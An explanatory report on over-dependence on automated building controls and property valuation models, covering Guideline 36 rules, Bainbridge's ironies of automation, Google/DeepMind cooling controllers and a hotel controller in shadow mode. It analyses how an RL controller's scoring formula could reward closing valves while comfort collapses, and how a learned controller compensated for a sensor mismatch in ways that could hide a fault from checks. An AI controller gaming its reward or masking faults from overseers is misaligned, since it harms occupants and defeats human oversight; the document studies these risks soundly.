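# Over-dependence on automated building systems that operators do not fully understand

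## How automated buildings and property pricing tools work, and what over-dependence means

A building management system (BMS) is the set of computers, controllers and sensors that runs a building's heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and alarms. Building engineers use it to keep rooms comfortable and machines cool. An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a property's market value from data. Lenders, tax assessors, investors and landlords use AVMs, and related tools that recommend rents, to price property. The two kinds of system work very differently, but they raise the same management problem. Both automate many small judgments that plant engineers or valuers once made, while somebody is still answerable for the results.

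Over-dependence means relying on an automated system without being able to predict its behaviour, detect its errors or work without it. An organisation can become over-dependent on software, or avoid doing so, however simple or complicated the software is.

### One office on a hot afternoon

On a hot afternoon, the sun warms a west-facing office to 25°C, one degree above its setpoint, the temperature the controls are meant to maintain. A wall sensor sends the reading to a controller above the ceiling, which opens a damper (a hinged plate) in the metal box where the air duct meets the room. Many commercial buildings use this arrangement. *Variable Air Volume Systems*, a maintenance guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, describes how the controller uses both room temperature and airflow to adjust the damper.

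Boxes all along the sunny side are opening at once, so the pressure in the main duct drops. A pressure sensor registers the drop and another controller speeds up the fan. More air now crosses the cooling coil, a bank of pipes carrying chilled water, and starts to leave it too warm, so a further controller opens the coil's water valve. Leaving moisture aside, the heat that the water carries off is

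Q = m × c × (T_out − T_in)

where m is the flow of water, c its specific heat, and the bracket the rise in its temperature across the coil. Two kilograms of water a second, warming by 6°C, remove about 50 kilowatts. The valve changes m.

Each of these loops measures a value, compares it with a setpoint, adjusts, and measures again. Supervisory control chooses the setpoints and leaves lower-level controllers to reach them. People still make some of these choices. For *How Occupants Affect Building Operators' Decision-Making*, Afroz, Hobson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 operators and managers. The interviewees decide settings such as running hours, default room temperatures and outdoor airflow largely on assumptions about who will be in the building.

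Much of the rest comes from a sequence of operation, the written rules by which a conventional BMS decides what equipment does. The American engineering society ASHRAE publishes a standard set, and *ASHRAE Guideline 36* (2021), a newsletter from the equipment manufacturer Trane, works through the rule for duct pressure. A box whose damper is more than 95 per cent open sends one "request". If it stays there for over a minute and still gets less than half the air it needs, it sends three. Every two minutes a central controller adds up the requests. If there are two or fewer, it lowers the pressure setpoint by 0.04 inches of water, which saves fan energy. If there are more, it raises the setpoint by 0.06 inches for each request above two, up to 0.15 inches at a time. Anyone who has the rule can work out the result by hand. For example, four requests raise a setpoint of 0.98 inches to 1.10. If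 six requests follow, the increase would be 0.24, but the cap limits it to 0.15, so the setpoint rises to 1.25.

A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, can make the same kind of choice. In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several controllers for a simulated office in Brisbane. In this method, a program tries actions in a simulator and training strengthens those that score well, in this case on energy or cost. One controller set the chilled water temperature each hour, to about 7.75°C when the cooling load was light and about 5.6°C when it was heavy, as on the hot afternoon. Nobody had written that relationship down, and the researchers found it by plotting the setpoint against the load.

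The learned controller's gains were uneven. When it set the chilled-water temperature, it used 0.18 per cent less energy than a fixed setpoint, which is within the modelling error. With a tank for storing cold water, it cut the weekly cost by 7.8 per cent, against 6.3 per cent for the best of the written rules. A hand-tuned rule did much better at cooling the building before the expensive evening hours, saving 12.0 per cent against the learned controller's 5.6 per cent. These results come from four small simulations with two training runs each, so they are weak evidence about any real plant, but they are a reason not to assume that a learned controller must be better.

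A controller can be supervisory, learned, both or neither, because "supervisory" describes where its decisions sit in the control chain and "learned" describes how it got its behaviour. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places for a learned controller: it can tune an existing feedback loop, replace the loop, work alongside a controller that plans ahead with a physical model, or supply setpoints and schedules from above. The position matters when something goes wrong. If engineers switch off a controller that only supplies setpoints, the valve and fan loops carry on with fixed targets. This is a fallback mode, a simpler way of running that the system returns to when its main controller fails or is turned off. A controller that drives the valve directly has no fallback mode unless somebody has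 built one.

### From sales records to a price

An automated valuation model (AVM) uses data on homes that have sold to estimate the value of other homes. The assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, uses one to value homes for property tax, and its software is public. *Fair Property Tax* (Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Staff first verify the sales and discard ineligible ones. They then link each remaining sale to facts about the property, its location, its neighbourhood and the date. A program uses this data to build a long series of decision trees, which are sets of branching questions about those facts. Each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones.

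The program measures error on the logarithm of price. For n sales it minimises

L = (1/n) × Σ (log predicted price − log sale price)²

With logarithms, the program measures errors relative to the sale price. A $200,000 home valued at $220,000 and a $2 million home valued at $2.2 million count as equally wrong, since both valuations are 1.10 times the sale price. To value an unsold home, the program runs the home's facts through all the trees, adds up the results and converts the total from a logarithm back into dollars.

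A model can do well on this measure and still make systematic errors. The researchers' own version of the Cook County model explained about 89 per cent of the variation in prices for sales it had not seen, but it overvalued cheaper homes relative to more expensive ones. The standard index of this bias was −0.088, so the ratio of estimated value to sale price fell by roughly 9 per cent each time a home's value doubled. Owners of cheaper homes would therefore pay more than their share of tax. A change to the training formula cut the bias by about half on held-out sales and by 39 per cent on sales from 2025. The office has since added one of the paper's two methods to its public software as an option.

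*Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* (2026) lists uses other than tax: managing portfolios, granting mortgages, judging whether a project is viable, and renting. Users usually do some arithmetic on the estimate before a transaction. Suppose a company's model values a house at $400,000. The company subtracts $12,000 for repairs, $28,000 for the costs of holding and reselling, and $10,000 for profit, and offers $350,000. If the model was 5 per cent too high, the house is worth about $381,000, and the company loses roughly $9,000 instead of making a profit. Sellers are also more likely to accept generous offers.

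A rent tool might calculate a figure for each flat by starting with what similar flats rent for, then adjusting for how many flats are empty and how many leases are about to end. A manager either accepts the figure or makes an override, a human decision that replaces the system's output.

### Three tests

Whether an organisation is over-dependent comes down to what its staff can do:

- Prediction. Can they say beforehand roughly what the system will do in given conditions?
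- Detection. Would they notice that it was wrong, soon enough to matter, from evidence that does not come from the system itself?
- Takeover. Can they do the work without it in the time available?

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. For example, engineers in an office tower with a learned controller might be unable to predict the next chilled-water temperature it will choose. The consequences would be mild, because separate thermometers would show a bad choice within minutes and one switch would return the plant to a fixed setpoint.

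Operators can miss a fault even in a simple system they understand well. For example, a school caretaker might know the heating rules by heart and be able to run the boilers by hand. If the outdoor sensor has drifted by four degrees and nobody looks at any other outdoor temperature, the boilers can burn too much fuel all winter without anyone noticing, because no room is cold and nobody complains.

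Operators can understand an automated system and still be unable to take over its work. For example, a lender might have a well-documented automated valuation model (AVM) and two surveyors who check a random batch of its valuations every week. The surveyors know how the model behaves and catch its mistakes. But the lender issues 900 valuations a week, and on the day the surveyors find a serious fault, they can replace perhaps twenty of them.

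Relying on something without fully understanding it is not by itself a fault. The duct-pressure rule makes an adjustment every two minutes, or 330 in an eleven-hour day, and no operator could sensibly do that by hand or follow it as it happens. Refusing the automation can also waste energy. *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, by Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues, collected results from 17 projects that reprogrammed air-handling units with rules of this kind and bought no new equipment. The median saving was 18 per cent of heating, cooling and ventilation energy. The researchers did not independently assess the savings that each project reported, but even half that figure would be worth having. How much of each ability is enough depends on how serious an error is and how fast it does harm, so a fault that only makes a meeting room stuffy can wait until Monday.

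### Why staff do not understand a system

*Finding comps*, a technical note from the Cook County Assessor's Office data team, acknowledges that the output of the office's model, which combines many decision trees, is hard to explain, and that the usual statistical explanations are not intuitive to the average person. The team therefore traces which past sales the model treated as most similar to a given home. Since September 2025, homeowners have been able to look up the five most significant sales behind their own valuation, according to the office's *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025).

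Researchers disagree about how much explanations of this sort help. Embaye and colleagues (2023), reviewed in *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026), argued that explanation methods can recover economically sensible price relationships from opaque models. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025) warns that an explanation may not match how the model reached its figure, and may give false comfort. A list of comparable sales at least lets a valuer go and look at the houses, whereas a chart of how much each feature contributed gives the valuer nothing outside the model to check it against.

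Vendor secrecy is a separate obstacle from complexity. Cook County publishes its code, but its model is still hard to follow. A controls supplier may ship a ten-line rule that any engineer would understand at once, inside a controller that the building's owner has no right to open. Research on readable models doesn't help that owner, who needs a contract that grants the right to inspect the controller.

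Missing documentation is another problem. McKew (2023), in *Are We Ready For AI Managed Buildings?*, recalls that many design engineers let the controls company's sales representative write the control sequences. When a problem appeared at start-up, the design engineer might not know the sequence in the contract. Operating records can also be missing. Virginia Tech's *Building Automation System Standards* (2022) mention how frustrating it is to troubleshoot a system and find that nobody set it up to store its readings properly.

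Staff turnover and outsourcing can undo good documentation. Josh Nicholson, a technology consultant, told The Fifth Estate, an Australian property publication, that large buildings once had senior engineers who knew them well, but owners now "roll through" one facility management company after another. The remaining staff are often stretched, and the people Afroz and colleagues interviewed each looked after between five and 160 buildings. McKew frequently saw staff switch automated systems to manual operation because they could not keep them running as designed, and he blames this partly on no one being assigned to run the BMS. He also describes an owner who hired the controls technician from the construction project and saved a little over $1 million on utility bills in the first year. This example is one consultant's recollection, and he admits that nobody has counted how many buildings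 have a dedicated operator.

Staff may therefore understand a rule-based system no better than a neural network. Nicholson gave the example of a truck that damaged an air-quality sensor at an industrial site on a Friday afternoon. The sensor reported that all the air was bad instead of reporting a failure, so a fan ran at full power all weekend. The rule worked as its author intended, but nobody had considered what it would do with a broken sensor. The duct-pressure rule has a similar weakness. One starved box sends three requests, which is one above the threshold, so a single jammed damper can push the setpoint from 1.0 inch to its ceiling of 2.0 in about 35 minutes and keep it there. ASHRAE's guideline suggests keeping a running total of each zone's requests and notifying the operator of a rogue zone, but this helps only if the building has an operator.

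### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of how competent staff lose control of an automated system. It is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with designers, who see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so operators are left with an arbitrary mix of the rest, including the hardest ones. Their main job is to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

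Taking over from an automated system requires physical skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, but after a long period of only monitoring, they may overshoot the target and oscillate around it as a novice would. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and unusual conditions require more skill than normal operation.

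Knowledge also fades without use. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

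Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarms fail. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In the hot-afternoon example, the only sign of a slowly clogging coil is a valve that opens a little further each week, until it is fully open and the room starts to warm. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task" because, if the owner installed the computer to make better decisions than a person can, the person has no good basis for judging those decisions.

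The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge cites a cockpit simulator study in which an autopilot improved performance when the work was complex, and she did not conclude that people should automate less. She proposed remedies such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift. She was wary of written procedures as a substitute, because they cannot cover every case and the operator is there to handle the rest. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, arguing that training, procedures and design tend to treat human variability as a liability, though few of them would work without it.

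Her argument fits buildings imperfectly. Many have no control room, and their problem is that nobody watches the system at all, so the half-hour limit on attention hardly matters. Rooms also warm slowly, which gives an unpractised engineer time to think, though a hall full of computers leaves much less. But her argument applies rather well to property valuation. If the model values ordinary terraced houses and sends the valuer only the unusual ones, the valuer faces harder cases with less and less recent experience of the ordinary market to judge them against.

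Two later terms describe parts of this. Skill fade is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It builds up over months or years, and an organisation may not discover it until it needs the skill. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when correct information that contradicts it is available. It can develop immediately, so a valuer with thirty years' experience who sees the model's estimate of $410,000 before visiting the house may find reasons to support that figure on her first day with the software.

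## DeepMind's cooling controllers in Google data centres and two commercial buildings

In 2016, people controlled the cooling in Google's data centres with advice from software. By 2018, a machine-learning system controlled it directly in some of them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the system with Google's engineers and later tested a similar controller at a university and in a commercial building. The data-centre industry still treats the 2016 result as its benchmark. The published accounts describe how the engineers intended to let people take back control of the cooling plant.

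### From advice to direct control

Servers give off heat whenever they run. Pumps, chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers carry it out of the building. The usual measure of the energy that a data centre spends on cooling and other overheads is power usage effectiveness:

PUE = energy used by the whole building / energy used by its computing equipment

A site with a PUE of 1.10 spends 10 units of energy on overheads for every 100 that reach the computers.

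According to Google (2014), Jim Gao, an engineer on its data-centre team, began the work in the time the company allows employees for projects outside their official jobs. He applied neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to the operating data the team collected every day.

Two years later, Google described a system that advised operators. Engineers trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the site's average future PUE. They trained two more groups to predict temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour. The system used these forecasts to test its own recommendations, which could reveal a setting that would lower PUE but push the temperature past its limit. Operators then vetted the advice and carried it out themselves.

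Google tested the system at one live data centre and reported a 40 per cent cut in the energy used for cooling. DeepMind (2016) published a graph of a typical test day, on which PUE fell sharply when the operators began using the recommendations and jumped back when they stopped. Google said the saving amounted to a 15 per cent cut in the site's overhead energy, which would lower a PUE of 1.10 to 1.085.

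*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned new practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. Gao said in written answers for Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* that the system had also suggested reducing a flow of cooling water that engineers would conventionally have increased. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked for the same savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao don't say how many hours this took. The later system chose new actions every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is too often for any shift to vet and enter them by hand.

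Carrying out the system's recommendations by hand had a benefit that the operators may not have noticed. They saw every recommendation before it took effect, which helped them learn to predict the system. They also kept running the plant themselves, and as Bainbridge argued, people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it. Direct control spared them the work but also took away this practice.

Every five minutes, the 2018 system's cloud software takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software discards combinations that would break its safety limits, picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre. The local control system there checks the instructions against its own limits and carries them out.

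Gamble and Gao claim an energy saving of 12 per cent when direct control began and about 30 per cent nine months later. The company measured this in kilowatts of energy input per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed), against the plant's performance before learned control. The smaller saving is not directly comparable with the 40 per cent of 2016, which used a different measure. The designers also gave up some energy savings for safety by confining the new system to a narrower range of operation.

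### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Five of them can work while the system is running even if nobody on shift understands the plant.

Before acting, the software estimates its confidence that each possible action is a good one and discards those with low confidence. This helps most in conditions that the training data barely covers, though a model can also assign high confidence to a bad action.

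Cloud control software depends more on constant communication with the physical plant than a controller in the basement does, because it could keep choosing actions from old readings if the connection failed.

Continuous monitoring checks that the system stays within its safety limits. If it doesn't, automatic failover puts the plant into what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state, which they do not define. Smooth transfer prevents sudden changes during the switch. For example, if the learned controller has been running with very cold water and the replacement settings are warmer, the plant can raise the temperature in steps instead of shutting down several machines at once.

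The other three safeguards depend on people who know the plant, though at different times. Two-layer verification is a check in the cloud followed by a check on site. Both checks are automatic, but Google's operators wrote the list of limits that the cloud software uses. These limits form a safety envelope, a set of bounds that a learned controller must stay within and cannot change by learning. The second check protects the plant if the cloud software has a fault or sends a garbled instruction, but not against a hazard missing from both the cloud and on-site lists.

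Backup rules are the second safeguard of this kind. When the learned controller is turned off, the plant returns to the written rules that conventional sites use all the time. The switch itself doesn't require an expert, but somebody has to revise the rules whenever the equipment changes, and that job is easy to neglect while the rules are not in use.

Human override depends most on operators' understanding of the system. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their decisions override the system's. But they have to notice an odd action, decide whether it is a mistake or an improvement, and act in time. Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, told Gamble and Gao that it was "amazing" to see the system use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A careful operator who had never seen this before might well have overridden it,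 while one used to seeing odd actions turn out well might let a real error through.

### The trial in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related controller in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it at two sites with Trane, which supplied the building management systems. One site was a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings. The other was a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

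The learned controller was supervisory. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water, the flow through the pumps and the number of cooling towers to run. It evaluated up to 100,000 combinations each time. The building managers, Trane and the researchers had agreed 59 limits on the settings, and the controller never proposed a combination that broke one. They also agreed 24 limits on what the sensors should read afterwards. The controller had to predict the effects of its actions to stay within these.

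It predicted them with ten neural networks, all trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where the networks disagreed, the controller treated the prediction as uncertain. It kept a combination of settings only if

μ_c + σ_c ≤ u

where μ_c is the average of the ten predictions for a sensor reading, σ_c is their standard deviation (a measure of how far they disagree), and u is the upper limit. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the total is 44.9°F and the combination survives. If it is 0.6°F, the total is 45.2°F and the controller rejects the combination, even though the average prediction is below the limit.

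The controller usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5 per cent of cases, it instead tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn from the result. The researchers retrained the networks every day.

#### What the facility managers wanted

The managers expected the new controller to match the existing one within a few weeks, although it gathered only about 300 new examples a day. They also wanted it to respect the limits they had always applied. Those limits were hard to write down because the managers could tell at once whether a situation was acceptable, but had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance, in mathematical form.

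The first lists of limits were too strict in places. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left the controller with no permitted action. At other times, the researchers compared the controller's choices with those made under the sequence of operation, the plant's written rules, and found that the limits forbade actions the plant had taken under those rules. Trane and the researchers relaxed those limits. Safety limits are a poor substitute for knowledgeable staff because they are built from the staff's knowledge, and part of that knowledge emerges only when somebody sees a bad result.

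Cooling engineers' knowledge also helped the researchers find a fault in the model that the usual measure of prediction error did not reveal. The existing rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical data contained little evidence of what would happen if they changed. A network trained on this data could predict energy use well without using the settings at all, which made it useless for choosing them. The researchers found the fault by testing the model on questions the engineers could already answer, such as whether two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling. They built a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests and used the combined score as their main criterion for releasing a new model.

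#### How the researchers measured the savings

In each three-month test, the learned controller and the existing rules ran the plant on alternate days, so that both operated in similar weather and under similar weekly patterns of use. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions still affected the plant. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling, and weighted the differences by how much time the plant had spent in each set of conditions.

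The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the existing rules did, and occupants were just as comfortable.

These results are better evidence than the Brisbane simulations by Zhao and colleagues, because they come from real plants and a fair comparison. Engineers had tuned the existing rules before the trial, which made the rules harder to beat. However, all the researchers worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, and the tests ran mostly in mild weather. Savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because machines near full capacity leave the controller few choices. A cautious owner could therefore hand the plant back to the rules on the hottest afternoons, when a mistake would matter most, and lose relatively little in savings.

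Engineers could understand how the learned controller achieved some of its savings. The existing rules kept the water returning from the cooling towers at a fixed temperature. The controller often made it colder, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers. Engineers who have seen this can write a better rule that does the same.

More troubling, the controller also learned to compensate for a mismatch between temperature sensors. One limit required the plant's supply water to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a master sensor in the shared pipe. Each chiller also had its own sensor, and in one instance a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master. Setting that chiller to 45°F therefore gave a master reading of 43°F. The controller set it to 47°F instead, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F.

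Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the chiller's sensor was reading high. But if the master sensor was reading low, the water was really 2°F too warm, and any automatic check that relied on that sensor would have missed the error. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor could also cause trouble, because a setpoint of 47°F would then produce water at 47°F until the controller adapted. An engineer who knew only the 45°F limit would have had difficulty predicting any of this. The simplest check would have been to measure the water with an independent thermometer.

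#### When control returned to the rules

The sequence of operation ran each plant by default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. Until then, this was close to shadow mode, in which a controller runs on live data and people record its advice without acting on it.

The plant automatically went back to the rules when the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or when it produced no action because of a software bug or conflicting limits. The researchers and Trane could also switch the controller off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. Requiring a manual restart gives someone a reason to find out what went wrong before the system returns.

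The daily alternation also meant that the fallback mode ran every other day, so staff would probably have noticed a fault in the rules quickly, and they regularly saw the plant working without the learned controller. Gamble and Gao do not say how often Google's data centres ran on their backup rules.

### Whether Google's system used reinforcement learning

Press reports called the 2018 system reinforcement learning. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* described it as working by trial and error. Gamble and Gao do not use the term "reinforcement learning" in their announcement. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) classes neural networks that predict PUE as predictive modelling, a separate category from reinforcement learning.

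Even within Google, researchers use the term "reinforcement learning" loosely. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, which Google's Lazic, Lu and colleagues presented at a 2018 conference, calls a different system an application of reinforcement learning, although the system planned ahead with a simple linear model. The paper describes DeepMind's earlier work as a predictive model of PUE. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) also uses the term broadly and includes cooling control that plans ahead among its examples.

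The best evidence that Google's data centres used reinforcement learning, as the press reported, is a statement by Luo and colleagues that the core of their own reinforcement learning algorithm was "similar to" the one used there. Several of them worked at DeepMind, so they were in a position to know, but the two systems may still have differed in a way that matters to operators. Luo and colleagues' controller deliberately tried uncertain actions on a working plant, whereas Gamble and Gao's account of the Google system mentions discarding such actions but not trying them. Operators need to know whether a controller experiments in order to predict its behaviour, and they cannot tell this from the label "reinforcement learning" alone.

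### What outsiders can verify

The three sets of savings rest on different comparisons.

| System | Reported saving | Basis of comparison | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory system, 2016 | 40% of cooling energy | Not fully described; a graph covers one day with the advice on and off | One data centre |
| Google's direct control, 2018 | 12%, rising to about 30%, in energy per ton of cooling | The plant's past performance | "Multiple" data centres |
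| Luo and colleagues, 2022 | About 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Existing rules on alternate days, in matched conditions | A university and a commercial building |

A comparison with past performance is hard to interpret without knowing how the company allowed for weather, equipment and demand. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth in savings to more training data, and their graph shows the number of training examples rising from about 12 million to over 80 million. Luo and colleagues also saw savings grow during their trial and offered three possible reasons: more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Google's graph does not separate these factors. Its line is also labelled as a twelve-month figure, although direct control had run for only about nine months, and the post does not explain the discrepancy.

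In 2016, Google promised to publish an account of how it had rolled out the system. Electronics Cooling (2018) observed that much of the company's data remained unpublished. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40 per cent claim has been criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility, and contrasts it with the 17.9 per cent cost reduction that Lazic and colleagues documented. Their system set fan speeds and water valves on a server floor after a few hours of cautious experiments. They published its equations, its limits on each control and the test conditions, so other engineers can criticise the method in detail without access to the building.

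The safeguards are harder to assess than the savings. Gamble and Gao publish no count of failovers, rejected instructions or human overrides. Even with a count, a year without overrides could mean that the controller worked well or that the operators had stopped questioning it. An outsider would want to know how often operators disagreed with the controller, which was right, and how the plant performed the last time it ran without the controller.

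Google's original claims have grown as others have repeated them. Data Centre Magazine (2026) wrote that Google deployed the networks across its global fleet from 2016, cutting cooling energy by 40 per cent and improving overall PUE by 15 per cent. Google had reported the 40 per cent from a single live site, and the 15 per cent referred to overhead energy. A 15 per cent cut to a PUE of 1.10 would give 0.935, which is impossible because the building would be using less energy than the computers inside it.

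### Cooling control in 2025 and 2026

Google's recent statements about cooling do not establish whether the 2018 system, or a successor, still runs the plants. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres for 2025, and its 2026 water commitments explain how it chooses between water and air cooling according to the state of local water supplies. Neither account describes learned control. The low PUE does not prove that such control is in use, because building design and climate also affect PUE.

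The figure suggests that other companies have more to gain. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) put the industry's average PUE at 1.52 in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, so the average respondent's site uses 52 units of energy for overheads for every 100 that reach the computers, compared with nine at Google.

Most operators are nevertheless unwilling to hand over control. The survey, by a company that certifies and studies data centres, asked which decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI system, not which they already do. Only 31 per cent would let it choose settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35 per cent in 2025, while 71 per cent would let it analyse sensor data or rank alarms. The question did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that reports about consumer chatbots shaped some opinions.

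In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Smolaks (2025) lists operators' specific objections to AI, which are loss of control, decisions that staff cannot inspect, unclear accountability and harm to how staff learn skills. He considers cooling one of the most promising uses of AI in data centres and says it has proven savings. He expects operators to prefer advisory systems in the short term because advice builds confidence, even though it saves less energy than direct control. Google's operators had moved from advice to direct control between 2016 and 2018.

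Several suppliers now sell direct control, including Phaidra, Etalytics and Vigilent. Vigilent, which has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, told Smolaks that its product had never caused an outage. It credited safeguards that turn on full cooling if the AI controls have a problem. This is the company's own claim, but the fallback is easy to understand. Full cooling wastes energy but protects the servers as long as the cooling equipment works.

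Independent results are still scarce. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a learned controller in a working data centre. Donnellan and colleagues say the few organisations with experience of AI made for data centres are reluctant to publish because they fear losing a competitive advantage. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve.

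In its outlook for 2026, Uptime Institute expected AI automation to move gradually from pilots into daily operations, with people remaining involved for now. Those people may be hard to find, since more than half of the operators in its survey had difficulty recruiting qualified candidates. A site that cannot staff its control room will struggle to use an override well.

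## A hotel cooling controller tested in shadow mode

A newer controller, designed for hotels, is at an earlier stage than the DeepMind controllers, which ran working plants. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes software that has calculated valve positions for 104 air-conditioning units at one hotel since 19 September 2026. The software runs in shadow mode, so it has not moved any valves, and the existing BMS still controls the cooling. The researchers claim no comfort or energy result on a real building.

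Shadow mode is safe for guests because the learned controller's recommendations are not carried out, but this also limits what the test can show. Suppose the BMS holds a valve 60 per cent open and the room stays at 23°C, while the learned controller recommends 30 per cent. The recommendation might have saved energy, or the room might have reached 27°C. Nobody can tell from the log, because the room responded to the BMS. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this and plan an active trial that compares the two systems on alternate days.

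### Three programs on one device

Each hotel has one small computer that runs a forecaster, a valve controller and an energy baseline.

The forecaster predicts the temperature that each unit will report five minutes later, then compares the forecast with the actual reading and adjusts itself slightly. Bad readings are dangerous because the forecaster would learn from them too, so five checks screen the data. One of them caps how far a single cycle can change the model. In a replay of 18 months of hotel records, the average error was between 0.16 and 0.45°C, depending on the type of unit. After three momentary spikes of 3.3 to 5.1°C in the readings, the forecasts settled within 45 minutes.

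The valve controller takes 21 inputs for each unit, including temperatures, humidity, weather and recent valve movements. It chooses how far to open the unit's chilled-water valve, from 0 to 100 per cent. For now, the software logs the forecasts beside these choices, but the forecasts do not affect the valve position.

The energy baseline estimates what the hotel would have used on a given day under its old controls. It is a formula that relies mainly on outdoor heat and humidity, and the researchers fit it only to days when the BMS was in charge. The saving on day d is

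S_d = Ê_d − E_d

where Ê_d is the estimate and E_d the metered energy. The baseline uses no data from the other two programs, so a fault in the controller cannot distort the estimate.

At a second hotel, the baseline's total for 46 days outside its training data came within 0.07 per cent of the metered total. Its errors on individual days were typically 9 to 13 per cent, but they largely cancelled out. The researchers calculate that measuring a 10 per cent saving even roughly would take about four weeks, and a 5 per cent saving about four months. At the hotel where the controller runs in shadow mode, the energy data will be missing until someone repairs a meter.

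### Two failures in development

In reinforcement learning, a flaw in the scoring formula becomes a flaw in the controller. Leaving aside small deductions for moving the valve and keeping it open, the formula was

score = 0.4 × C + 0.6 × F

C is the comfort score, which is 0 when the temperature is within half a degree of its target and falls to −1 when it is two degrees away. F is the energy score, which falls as a unit's energy use rises above a target.

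Ali and colleagues gave the controller no bonus for using less energy than the target, because a bonus would let it earn points by closing the valve while comfort collapsed. For example, suppose the bonus were one point per unit of energy below the target, and closing the valve brought consumption one unit below it. The controller would gain 0.6 for energy and lose at most 0.4 for comfort, since C never falls below −1. It would score at least 0.2, compared with 0 for keeping the room comfortable while using the target amount of energy.

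Removing the bonus may not be enough, because a closed valve still avoids the deduction for high consumption. For a fresh-air unit, that deduction is 1.5 points per unit of energy above the target. Cooling that used half a unit too much would lose 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 points, more than the maximum penalty for discomfort. How often this happens depends on the scale for energy, but the cap on the comfort penalty is a weakness regardless. In one training run, the temperature was more than two degrees off target for 11 to 51 per cent of the steps. The comfort score doesn't change beyond two degrees, so during those steps it gave the program no information about which settings were worse.

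The other failure was in the simulator. The researchers had no physical model of the hotel and no permission to experiment on it, so they built a simulator from BMS logs. It predicted the effect of a valve setting by finding the seven most similar moments in the logs and using what had happened next.

But the log was recorded while the existing loops were controlling the building. They opened valves when rooms were hot and closed them when rooms were cool, so hot rooms and open valves appeared together throughout the data. For most units, moving the simulated valve had no effect. For some, the simulator reproduced the pattern in the log, so opening the valve made the simulated room hotter instead of cooler. A controller trained this way could learn to close the valve in a hot room.

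The researchers found the problem by comparing the simulator with the raw data. In the real records, valve opening and energy use rose together, but in the simulator they moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units. The researchers corrected the energy predictions and later abandoned the simulator. They had written down the pass marks for each training run in advance, which they say helped them recognise the simulator's defects instead of tuning around them.

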